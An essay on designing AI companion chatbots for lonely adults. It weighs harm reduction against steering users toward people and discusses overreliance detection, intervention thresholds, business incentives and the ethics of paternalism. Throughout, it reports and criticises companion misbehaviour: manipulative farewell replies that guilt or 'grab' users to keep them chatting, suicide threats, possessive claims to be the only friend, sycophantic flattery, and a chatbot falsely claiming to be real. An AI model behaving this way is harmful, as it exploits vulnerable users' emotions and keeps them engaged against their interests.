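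The more relevant figure for redirection is the 56% who said ElliQ helped them connect with other people, which is about 97 people, or 35% of everyone asked. If their answers are accurate, that is still a respectable number for a group who mostly live alone, but the survey didn't count calls or visits.

There is still no independent evidence on whether ElliQ works. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a randomised trial among people aged 70 or over who live alone, with a waiting-list control group. The trial planned for 100 participants and enrolled 54. The entry lists it as completed but gives no results. In October 2026, UTMB was recruiting people aged 65 and over for a state-funded study in which they would use the robot at home for about eight weeks. The study covers how people use ElliQ and whether it fits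 into their lives, which would at least show how many ignore it. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step should be a randomised trial comparing ElliQ with something else.

### What would have to be true for the widower

The widower would have to be lonely in large part because he lacks company. He would also have to be able to get to the club, hear what people say there and afford it, and the members would have to be people he could like. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* similarly concludes from the research as a whole that help is more likely to work when the person has the problem it targets, the method fits the main barrier, and somebody supports the person in taking part.

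A designer could learn much of this by having the companion ask him whether he wishes he saw more people, whom he enjoyed seeing before his wife died, and what put him off the club. If he says that he can't follow a conversation in a noisy room, a hearing test or a quiet lunch with one old friend is a better suggestion than the club. If he says he is content, the companion has no reason to think that going on Thursday would help. If he agrees to try something, the companion could ask a month later whether he has gone back and whether he was glad he went.

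His answers can't show whether redirection works for people like him, because he might have rung his friend anyway. To find out, a company could randomly assign isolated users who say they want more company to one of four versions of the product. The first would offer no prompts, the second would make a general suggestion to see people, the third would use the named-friend method with follow-up, and the fourth would hand willing users over to a human link worker. Researchers would count calls, visits and meetings each week, confirm some of these with the friends or groups involved, and measure loneliness after three and six months. They would also record who switched the prompts off or left for another app.

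The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they took the advice. Suppose human contact lowers loneliness by 0.32 standard deviations, the figure for befriending and similar support, but only 40% of users act on the prompt. The average benefit would then be about 0.13 standard deviations, and the trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. That is far more than most loneliness researchers can recruit, but a small fraction of a popular companion's users. If only the link workers helped, the company would have to decide whether to pay for them.

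## How would a harm-reduction companion work?

The widower will probably talk to his companion again tonight, whether or not anyone funds link workers. A harm-reduction designer accepts this and tries to make those three hours less harmful to him. The six principles that Hawk and colleagues drew from an HIV clinic suggest some ways to do this.

| Principle | What the companion would do |
|---|---|
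| Humanism | Accept that his fondness for it gives him something, without calling it an addiction |
| Pragmatism | Help with his sleep even if he never cuts his hours |
| Individualism | Ask what he wants from the evenings, since a night-shift nurse may have good reason to chat at 3 a.m. |
| Autonomy | Let him set, change and remove his own limits |
| Incrementalism | Count one night in bed by midnight as progress, and expect a bad week around his wife's birthday |
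| Accountability without termination | Remind him of the bedtime he chose, but never lock him out or turn cold when he misses it |

Nobody has tested these behaviours together, and autonomy is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what he would prefer to want. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who would like one but is also trying to quit. Similarly, the widower may decide at noon to stop at midnight, then want another hour when midnight comes. A harm-reduction companion would mention his earlier decision once and go along with his answer. It could also offer a firmer lock that only he could switch on.

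### What the designer would take out

In *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, Raedler, Swaroop and Pan argue that many of the harms of companions are foreseeable and preventable because they result from design choices. If they are right, designers can reduce harm considerably just by removing features. The best-studied place to start is the moment when a user says goodbye.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. They used GPT-4o to play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app and checked whether the chatbot's reply used emotional pressure to delay the exit. Five of the apps did this in an average of 37.4% of replies: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The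 sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others made the chatbot sound hurt, hinted that the user would miss out on something, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies at random. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, about 42 seconds after the chatbot pleaded with them, and 98 seconds after it said, "before you go, I want to say one more thing." A second experiment found that the "before you go" reply made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

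Many people were polite even while the chatbot pestered them. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. One person whose chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

An extra minute and a half is trivial in itself, and these people had met the chatbot that day, but for someone trying to get to bed it could easily restart the conversation. The remedy is easy, because the ordinary farewell in the experiment is a good design: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day."

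Other retention habits appear in the middle of conversations. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions ended nearly every reply with a question. One man said he felt down, talked about it and felt better. His companion then asked him to describe the feeling and say whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief". A designer could let the companion stop asking questions once the user feels better.

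Some companions also claimed to need the user. One woman told hers every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When another tried to leave a jealous character, it threatened suicide. She told the researchers she is now scared to try an AI relationship again.

Companions can be quite subtle in claiming to be a user's only true friend. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her. Another woman's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, then added, "But until then, you always have me." The encouragement is worth keeping, but no company can guarantee that a companion will always be there.

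Flattery is harder to remove, because people like it and it can be mistaken for kindness. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it answered that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do." She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. The companion might have done better to sympathise with her and ask whether there was anything she wished she had stuck with.

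A sample of sixteen people, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common any of this is. But designers should make sure that a companion never threatens suicide, even if they don't know how often this happens.

Deleting bad replies may not be enough if their cause remains. Knox and colleagues link possible causes to companions' traits, and those traits to harms. For example, clinginess, which they call high attachment anxiety, might come from training text full of jealous lovers, from software tuned to prolong conversations, or from a business that earns more when people stay. It might isolate users from other people. If the training text is the cause, engineers can teach the model better replies. If the tuning is the cause, the model could still use teasers after a filter blocks its pleading, and teasers worked better than pleading.

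Knox and colleagues offer these links as hypotheses, and the audit of farewells could not establish which cause was responsible. Users write many of the characters themselves, and Character.AI has hosted one called "possessive boyfriend."

### What the designer would add

The CARE framework (comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit) covers much of what a designer might add. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) bases it on 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Nobody has tested the framework in a product, and a 71-year-old differs from a teenager in many ways, but most of it applies to him too.

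Designing for comprehensive needs means planning for uses the company did not intend. For example, a man may open an entertainment app because he wants a father figure. Attachment-awareness means not assuming that he has loving people to go back to, so if he says he is lonely, the companion would not give a stock reply about friends and family.

Respectful empathy means supportive replies that are honest about what the chatbot is. Namvarpour and colleagues think consistency helps people more than flowery language, and cite a study in which users valued a chatbot that remembered a health complaint and asked about it later. They also suggest pointing out what the user has done. The widower's companion could tell him that he has cooked for himself four nights in a row, without claiming to feel proud.

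The right level of warmth is hard to choose, because a cold companion might not comfort people, and Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth. It would make sense for designers to keep the companion attentive, drop its simulated feelings, and measure attachment at each level of warmth before release.

Making the companion a coach or guardian instead of a romantic partner may not make it safer either. *Frictionless Love* reports signs of disruption to daily life more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with romantic companions. The researchers inferred these signs from Reddit posts, and people may turn to a coach because their lives are already disrupted. Even so, replacing a girlfriend character with a life coach would need testing before it could be called harm reduction.

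A companion could make leaving easier by finishing the story or thought, saving the place and letting the user go. Research on video games found that players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before stopping. Namvarpour and colleagues also propose usage tracking and personal limits. In a harm-reduction product the user would control both, so the widower could see that he had stayed past midnight on five nights this week, or turn the display off.

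Some users need a way to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues describe a Replika user who worried about what would happen to "her" if he could no longer log in. They point to Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion could offer a similar ending to a user who asked for one, but if it began to leave without being asked, the company would be practising discouragement.

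The company also needs a plan for its own failure. At minimum, it should give users advance notice and a copy of their conversations, which is close to what China's rules already require. Knox and colleagues suggest going further, with insurance to keep the servers running or a contract that makes the company release its code.

### How to tell reliance from overreliance

Designers who don't want to treat fondness for a companion as a sign of trouble need other signs to look for. Nguyen and colleagues list 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. The behaviours include treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, letting it judge one's emotional decisions, and returning to it compulsively.

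The most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, is also the least informative. It appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations that contained any of the 14 behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues think it becomes informative only when it recurs alongside others, such as dependence or distress. About one user message in ten showed at least one of the behaviours, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages.

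The researchers tested how well three openly available language models could detect each behaviour. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how many real cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are right. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached their standard of 0.7. The best score for detecting deference to the chatbot's emotional judgement was 0.93, while the best score for detecting treatment of the chatbot as a genuine companion only just met the standard.

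The models never detected the other two behaviours, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively. The researchers had found only five examples of the first and one of the second. A designer would particularly want to catch these behaviours because they are the signs closest to displacement and dependence, but transcripts may be the wrong place to look for them. A company's usage records would show that someone had closed and reopened the app six times in an hour, and the companion could ask users whether they were seeing less of their friends.

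The detectors would also do worse in use than in the tests, because the behaviour they look for would be rarer. One test message in five contained the target behaviour, but deference appeared in only about 7 messages in 1,000 across the full set of conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the real cases in a test, and 90% of its alarms are right. This means it wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. At the same rates, in 1,000 ordinary messages it would catch about 6 of the 7 real cases and raise about 25 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

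The real figure could be better, because half of the other messages in the tests contained similar behaviours and were deliberately hard to tell apart. It could also be worse, because the models could read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live system could do only by waiting.

Looking across many sessions should reduce false alarms. A system could ignore single alarms, compare each month with the same user's earlier months, and respond only when several signs rose together. This would filter out random errors but not those caused by a user's habits. A man who ends every evening with "you're the boss" will set off the same detector each time, so the companion should ask him about it before drawing conclusions.

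Nobody yet knows which patterns come before harm. Only 63 users in the study had dated messages, and half of those users had histories covering less than about two and a half hours.

Such a system would also have to read months of intimate conversation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, or that a company could use the results to increase engagement. A list of people who find it hard to leave would be valuable to anyone selling them something. The researchers ran their own detectors on local computers, without sending the conversations to an outside AI company. A companion could run its detectors on the user's phone, store counts instead of quotations, let him see the counts and delete them after a few weeks. If users could also switch the system off, it would miss some who needed it, but a harm-reduction designer would probably accept that.

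### When should the companion step in?

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *F* be the harm of acting when nothing is wrong, and *B* the harm that acting prevents when something is. If *p* is the chance that something is wrong, acting does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. That is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

Suppose a gentle question causes an untroubled user 1 unit of annoyance and spares a troubled one 4 units of harm. Asking is then justified if there is at least a 20% chance that the user is troubled, so an alarm that is right one time in five is just accurate enough. If locking the account prevented the same harm but caused an untroubled user 16 units of annoyance, the company would need to be 80% sure. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen and colleagues also recommend stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and they don't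 think automated detection alone can justify a drastic one.

| Step | What leads to it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Long hours, affection or confiding, with no sign of harm | None | Trouble grows unnoticed |
| 1. Adjust the replies, for example by asking for the user's own view first | Deference or distress that recurs over weeks | The companion seems less helpful | The user trusts his own judgement less |
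| 2. Ask whether something is wrong | Several signs together, or a complaint such as lost sleep | He feels watched or patronised | The harm continues until he mentions it |
| 3. Offer a limit, a planned break or an introduction to a link worker | He agrees that there is a problem | He starts to doubt something that was helping him | He goes on losing sleep, money or friends |
| 4. Bring in human help now | Signs that his life is in danger | Fright, lost trust, perhaps an unwanted visit | He may die |

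A single message can justify step 4, and the system should then go straight to it. Within that step, asking a direct question and giving a crisis number carry little risk, so weak evidence is enough for them. Sending someone to the user's door requires much stronger evidence.

A companion should also find out what human help a user can afford and reach before recommending it. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

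The companion would not intervene just because the widower talked to it for three hours a night and was fond of it. If he began asking every evening whether he was right to argue with his son, after a few weeks it would start asking what he thought before it answered. If he complained about lying awake at two in the morning, it would ask about that straight away, and if he wanted help, he could pick a time to stop talking each night. A month later, the companion would ask how he was sleeping. If he was sleeping well, it would drop the subject, even if he still talked for three hours.

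One night he says he'll be with his wife soon. He may be expressing his faith, or he may be planning to kill himself, and no detector can reliably tell which from one sentence. The companion should ask him plainly whether he is thinking of ending his life. If he says yes, it should put him in touch with a crisis line and stay in the conversation while he calls. If he laughs and says he meant in thirty years, the question has only embarrassed him for a moment.

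### What companies do now

Companies already combine harm reduction and discouragement. OpenAI uses both forms of discouragement in ChatGPT to pursue a harm-reduction target. Its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update was also harm reduction, because it changed the product without trying to reduce the time people spent on it. Knox and colleagues quote OpenAI admitting that the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

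Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is a form of restriction. The ban doesn't cover adults, and the audit found that about a quarter of the company's chatbots' farewells were manipulative, which fits neither harm reduction nor discouragement. Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares," but nearly a third of its farewells pressured the user to stay. Both companies may have changed their products since 2025. Even so, the audit is a reason to judge a company by what its chatbot writes to users as well as by what the company promises.

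### Can a company that profits from use be trusted with harm reduction?

A companion company could adopt the language of harm reduction to protect its sales, as the tobacco companies did. It could publish a page about user autonomy, keep the teasers and describe every long session as the user's free choice.

Market pressure won't reliably prevent this. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how they would react. When the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm, people's intention to stop using the app averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. After the teaser it averaged 43, so users were unlikely to quit over the tactic that kept them longest. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a more direct way to profit. Her AI boyfriend would block her after a quarrel, and she had to pay once she had used up her free messages trying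 to win him back.

A company could judge its safety staff by how many users leave at their first goodbye, keep the bedtimes they set, or regret the previous night's session, and pay no bonus for longer use. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, so minutes of use are a poor measure of value. But if the company chooses its own measures, it can pick ones that make it look good.

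Outside audits would make that harder. The audit of farewells needed only 200 short conversations per app and two people to read the replies, so a regulator could repeat it every few months with new wording. This kind of audit would not show how a companion behaves after a year with the same person. Auditors would need access to the company's records to study that, with strict protection for users' privacy.

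Publishing the results could also help users in court. Knox and colleagues note that gamblers rarely succeed when they sue casinos for exploiting addiction. However, several American courts have been more open to claims that a technology company failed to warn people about a danger it knew of. A company would struggle to claim it didn't know about a danger described in a published audit.

Flat pricing removes the reward for each extra message or advertisement, but the evidence that it would be enough to prevent manipulation is weak. Of the three audited apps that carried advertising, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had the lowest of the five that manipulated at all. Replika carried no advertising and still had a rate of 31%. A subscription business needs to keep customers from cancelling, and a clingy companion may do that as effectively as it prolongs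 conversations.

The remaining option is to remove the profit motive. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. None of its 200 farewells was manipulative, and a true rate above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one that was. Flourish is only one app, and its purpose is unusual, but it shows that a companion can let people leave without manipulating them.

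A health service or library could go further and pay a fixed annual fee for a companion, so that nobody earned more when a user stayed up longer talking to it. It would have to avoid judging the service by how much people used it, or there would again be pressure to increase use. It would also need to protect users from budget cuts. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the software if the funding ended, so that the widower could keep his companion.

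## Is it right to steer a lonely adult away from an AI companion?

Suppose the widower's companion is as harmless as a designer can make it. It lets him end the conversation at midnight, it never claims to love him, and nobody earns more money when he keeps talking. Supporters of discouragement could still want it to nudge him toward the club, and supporters of harm reduction could still object. More trials would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what he is entitled to decide and what a good life would include.

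### The right to choose one's own company

The simplest argument for leaving him alone comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher of liberty. Applied to companions, it runs:

1. A competent adult may decide what mainly concerns himself, even if others think he is deciding badly.
2. How the widower spends his evenings mainly concerns himself.
3. He is a competent adult.
4. So nobody may restrict his use of a companion for his own good.

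Dworkin's *Paternalism* quotes Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect others. Mill also thought that choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) quotes his remark that a man's way of living is best "because it is his own mode." If so, pushing the widower into a better evening would take away some of its value, because he would not have chosen it himself.

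Some philosophers reject the first premise. They argue that reasonable people would agree in advance to some interference, such as seat-belt laws, because they know they give too little weight to the future. The widower might likewise agree to a midnight lock, but a company can ask him instead of guessing.

The second premise is not quite true either. An old friend who no longer hears from him has lost something, but the friend has no right to his time, and few people would force him to stay in touch. If he were neglecting a small child, others could step in for the child's sake.

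The argument protects users more than companies. Banning companions for adults would be paternalistic even though the law would restrain only the seller, because it would override buyers who had agreed to the risk. Banning the manipulative farewells is different, since nobody agrees to have his goodbye ignored. If the argument is sound, a designer should tell the widower what he needs to know, let him set his own limits and impose none.

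### A second-best good

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a more emotional case for accepting companions, which depends on need rather than rights:

1. Companions comfort some lonely people.
2. Some of those people have no real prospect of anything better.
3. It is cruel to withhold a lesser good from someone who can't have the greater one, unless the lesser good does more harm than good.
4. So it is cruel to withhold companions from those people.

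Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, describes people who have outlived all their friends or who stay home because of blindness or incontinence. The rich can pay for company, but there is not enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener every day. He writes that refusing even to explore AI companionship can begin to feel "almost cruel." The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett objects that someone with a frightening diagnosis wants care from other people, not a chatbot's advice. Bloom agrees but points out that not everyone can get that care.

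The comfort is real, at least for an evening, so most of the dispute is about the second premise. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is misleading to ask older people whether they would prefer a robot to nobody, because a society could instead pay for human carers, perhaps for fewer hours. That is right for a government writing its budget. But the widower has no carer tonight, and making his AI companion colder would not get one hired.

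A designer who accepts this argument must keep the comfort available whether or not the user visits the club. The argument does not justify telling users that a companion is the best they can hope for.

### When is the choice really his own?

Both arguments depend on assumptions about the user that are sometimes false. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to test the first argument. He accepted what he called soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice is not fully voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows interference with fully voluntary choices.

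Mill gave the example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, lists misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgment among the things that make a choice nonvoluntary.

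**Loneliness that clouds judgment.** Lonely people tend to expect rejection, so the widower may think the club is less friendly than it is. A soft paternalist could have the companion question that belief but would then accept his answer. If loneliness alone made choices involuntary, lonely people would also lose the right to decide whom to marry or whether to sell their homes. A determined paternalist can abuse the line between voluntary and involuntary choices by calling any unwise choice "clouded," and *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) questions whether Feinberg drew that line in the right place. Clouded judgment also affects the second-best argument, since a man who says nobody would want his company may be wrong.

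**Preferences shaped by rejection.** A woman whose colleagues mocked her for years may say she prefers a chatbot, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A useful question is whether she would still prefer it if kind company were available. If she wants friends and the chatbot is keeping her from finding them, even a weak paternalist could justify stepping in, because her means are defeating her own ends. If she truly prefers the chatbot, only a strong paternalist, who would overrule people's ends, could object. Taking the chatbot away would not undo the mockery in either case, and the second-best argument still applies until somebody offers her better company.

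**Dementia.** *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) recounts the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. Feinberg's test would have let someone stop him from leaving. But Bloom includes cognitively impaired people among those for whom offering comfort is "simply humane," so changing what the chatbot may claim is better than removing it.

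It is harder to decide whether a companion should correct a mistake that comforts someone. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, note that caregivers often need to use misdirection or white lies, and ask whether robots should do the same. A woman who asks every evening when her late husband will be home might grieve again each time a companion told her he had died. It could ask her about him instead, but the people who know her, not a software company, should make that decision.

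**Minors.** Mill thought that people who want to interfere with an adult must justify it, but for a child he put the burden of proof on those who object. So a 14-year-old can't use the first argument against a ban, though the ban might still be bad for him. The second-best argument seldom applies to teenagers, since most see people their own age every day, but it may apply to a bullied boy in a remote village.

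### What a simulated friend lacks

The main argument for steering starts from the value of friendship:

1. A good life includes friends who actually care about you, as well as the feeling that somebody does.
2. An AI companion does not care about anyone.
3. So an evening with one lacks something valuable, however pleasant it is.
4. Designers should steer people toward what is more valuable.
5. So a companion should steer its users toward human friends.

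*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) gives the classic support for the first premise. Nozick imagined a machine that could make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was happening. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person. He later added that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which, without the child knowing, the child's spouse was unfaithful and the grandchildren felt only hatred.

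Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, the widower knows that he is talking to a program, and he makes real choices about what to tell it. Nozick also limited his argument to whether the machine offered the best possible life. He wasn't asking whether it beat "extremely dire alternatives," and he thought its pleasures might be acceptable "in limited doses." His argument gives a good reason not to want a life made up only of AI companions, but it gives little reason to object to spending three hours with one instead of watching television.

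Sparrow and Sparrow go further and call it unethical to use robots for emotional care. They argue that robots can't care, so people feel cared for only if they are deluded, even if unconsciously. People want to be loved, not to believe falsely that they are. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that deceiving people harms them and treats them as objects to be managed, even if the aim is to make them happy.

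But many users don't seem to be deluded. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares them to readers who weep over a character they know is invented. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend Leo, said she did not believe he was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real." Hornsby's thesis on friendship with robots argues that users who believe the robot is their friend are delusional, while those who only imagine it are playing a game, and that the two cases raise different ethical concerns.

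Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that a user who wasn't fooled might enjoy a robot as one enjoys an interesting view from a window, which is a poor substitute for human contact. They also doubted that any robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Some people now keep using an AI companion for a year or more, so the comparison to a window view seems too weak.

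Their best point, which doesn't depend on delusion, is that people can give recognition that a machine can't. When a housebound woman tells her cleaner where she wants her chair, and the cleaner moves it, another person has taken her wishes seriously. A robot could move the chair just as well, but she would not get that recognition. Friends also make inconvenient demands, such as asking for a lift to the hospital, and the widower's companion never gives him that chance to help.

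### Can a machine be a friend anyway?

The philosopher John Danaher has defended friendship with machines, most fully in Danaher (2019), *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*. In an earlier post for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, he answered the case against it. Aristotle's highest kind of friendship is often said to require shared values, honesty, equality and a varied life together. Critics argue that a robot has no inner life and so can't share anyone's values. Danaher replies that nobody can see into a human friend's mind either, and that people judge their friends by how they behave, so a robot that behaved well enough would meet the same standard.

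Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, answers that behaviour is evidence of friendship, not friendship itself. In her example, Ala is kind to Pia and says he cares about her, but only because her popularity protects his own status. If Pia found out, she wouldn't think his behaviour had made him a good friend. Kind behaviour in humans usually comes from kind feelings, but Klingsheim thinks we know that today's AI has none. If she is right about that, her reply succeeds against Danaher's claim about the highest kind of friendship.

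Danaher's second reply, which matters more for design, is that most human friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal, yet people value them for pleasure or usefulness. A tennis partner can lie about his job without spoiling the game. Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) similarly treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Whether such relationships are genuine remains contested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but the widower's evenings can be worthwhile either way.

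Sparrow and Sparrow concede that if machines came to feel real affection, there would presumably be nothing wrong with replacing human relationships with them. Klingsheim argues, however, that a being that could truly be a friend would be a slave if people could buy and sell it. In her example, Anya buys an AI called Em for company, Em grows to care about her, and Anya then sells Em to pay for a new car.

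The argument for steering is weakest at its fourth step, because friendship can be better than a companion without giving a designer any reason to push people toward it. Friendship can be better than reading novels too, but librarians don't steer lonely readers away from books. The step needs evidence that companions displace friendship, and that evidence is still thin for isolated people. If the widower understands what a companion lacks and prefers it anyway, he has made no factual mistake, so steering him against his wishes would be strong paternalism.

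The earlier steps still imply that a designer should not make the companion pretend to care. Luria suggests that it can be supportive without saying "I also feel that way sometimes" or pretending to pause for thought. Knox and colleagues would also avoid a companion that is always warm and never critical, so that users can still tolerate the friction of human relationships.

### Should loneliness hurt?

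Bloom, who thinks it almost cruel to deny companions to some people, also makes the best-known argument for worrying about everyone else:

1. The pain of loneliness pushes people to repair their social lives.
2. A companion relieves the pain without repairing anything.
3. So people who could have made the repair are less likely to.
4. So the relief leaves them worse off in the long run.

Part of this is the comparison of loneliness with hunger, which has little direct evidence behind it so far. Bloom adds that people learn from loneliness, because it makes them ask what they are doing to drive others away and try harder with those they still have. He imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when he is boring someone, because his companion always acts captivated, and an adult who forgets how to apologise. That worry is a better reason to make a companion's replies franker than to shorten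 its sessions. For example, a companion could tell the teenager that most people would have changed the subject by now.

The first premise is true only of people who can act on the pain. Bloom makes an exception for those who can't, "especially the elderly or the cognitively impaired," for whom loneliness is needless suffering. His exception depends on what a person can do about the loneliness, and age is a poor guide to that. The exception doesn't cover a healthy 71-year-old who lives near a friendly club, but it may cover a housebound 30-year-old.

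Even for people who can act on their loneliness, more pain isn't always more useful. A man with a broken leg doesn't need to keep hurting to remember to see a doctor, though the pain may stop him from walking on it too soon. Likewise, the widower may already know that he is lonely and why. The wariness that comes with long loneliness can also make it harder for him to connect with people.

If Bloom is right, an AI companion should simply comfort users who have no way to find company. With users who could find it, the companion might offer comfort first and then ask what they would like to be different. It will sometimes misjudge who could find company. A housebound man who gets advice about clubs will probably complain, but a man who could find company and gets only comfort may never notice what he missed.

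### Is a gentle prompt paternalistic?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering thinks it will do them good. A companion that cuts the widower off after an hour, when he never asked it to, meets all three conditions. Telling him that the club meets on Thursday at two isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with his liberty or autonomy. Philosophers usually contrast giving people information with paternalism.

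Many prompts fall between these, and resemble what the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call nudges. A school canteen that puts fruit at eye level makes pupils more likely to take it, but still lets them choose cake. Defenders of nudges say some arrangement is unavoidable, since the food has to go somewhere. A companion also has to open the conversation somehow, and "Did you see anyone today?" nudges the user in a way that "How was your day?" does not.

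A nudge is more objectionable when it manipulates people, for example by deceiving them or playing on their emotions. "Your wife would have wanted you to go" may be true, but it uses the widower's grief to persuade him. It would also have more force from a companion he is fond of than from a poster in the library. If the companion turns cooler after he declines, it penalizes him for refusing.

Repeating a prompt changes its effect even if the words stay the same. The first mention of the club gives him information, but by the twentieth he learns only that his previous nineteen answers didn't count. He is still free to refuse, so Mill's principle may give little reason to object, but the repetition treats his decisions about his own life as provisional until he makes the right one.

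Repeated prompts about "real" people may also make the widower ashamed of his evenings with the companion, so that he hides them from his son or his doctor, who might have helped him. Existing research doesn't show how often this would happen, though some older people have found companion robots patronising.

Saying nothing isn't always respectful either. If a man complained of loneliness every night to a friend who never mentioned a club he could join, the friend would seem indifferent. An AI companion should ask him once whether he would like to hear about such things, and raise the subject again only if something changes, such as his saying that he misses company. If he agrees to hear about them, the suggestions are no longer paternalistic.

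### Does harm reduction give up on isolated people?

Harm reduction has ethical problems of its own. While campaigning for president in 2000, George W. Bush said that needle exchange signalled "nothing but abdication." Kleinig (2008), in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, disagrees with him but raises a subtler version of the complaint. A 2002 report for the Australian government defended needle exchange because it cost less than treating AIDS and hepatitis C. Kleinig supported the programmes but found this argument disturbing because it was based on taxpayers' savings and left out the suffering of people who inject drugs. Programmes then got money to prevent expensive infections, but too little to help their clients with the rest of their lives.

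A council could do the same with companions. It might buy them because they cost less than home visits, then record fewer complaints of loneliness and cut the visits. Sparrow and Sparrow suspected that managers in aged care would use robots to replace people, whatever the designers intended, because staff made up 75–80% of the running costs of high-care homes in Australia. Even a robot that replaced only a cleaner could take away the one conversation a resident had that day.

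Danaher thinks it far-fetched that anyone would force older people to deal only with robots. He expects many relatives to stay away with or without robots, because they find the care unpleasant, and he thinks an ageing society cannot avoid using robots to some extent. A robot might even improve the visits that remain. If it helps a frail man wash and dress, his son can visit more as an equal and less as a carer. That possibility is attractive, but it only helps people whose relatives still visit.

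Harm reduction makes resignation easier, but doesn't require it. On Kleinig's own account, staff may offer help with stopping, and even encourage it, as long as the offer doesn't drive away the people the service is for.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose a test for the funders. A representative sample of older people would get time and access to both roboticists and critics, then choose between robots and realistic alternatives, including human care for fewer hours. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that the participants would reject most caring robots. A designer doesn't control a council's budget, but could count how many users asked for human company and couldn't get it, and publish the total. That would make it harder for a council to assume that users who don't complain are satisfied.

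### Can the company that causes the harm claim to reduce it?

Unlike needle-exchange workers, who didn't sell heroin, a companion company makes the product, decides how affectionate it is, and profits from it. When it says it is reducing harm, it can sound as if it is offering protection from harm it causes.

Voinea and colleagues argue that a companion company is morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though it can't fully control what the chatbot writes. They contrast the company with Goethe. After he published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but he could not watch each reader or rewrite the ending for one in trouble. A companion company can monitor use and change the product after release. It also designs companions to blur the line between fiction and reality. Luria gives the example of a Meta chatbot that told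 a Facebook group it had a gifted and disabled child.

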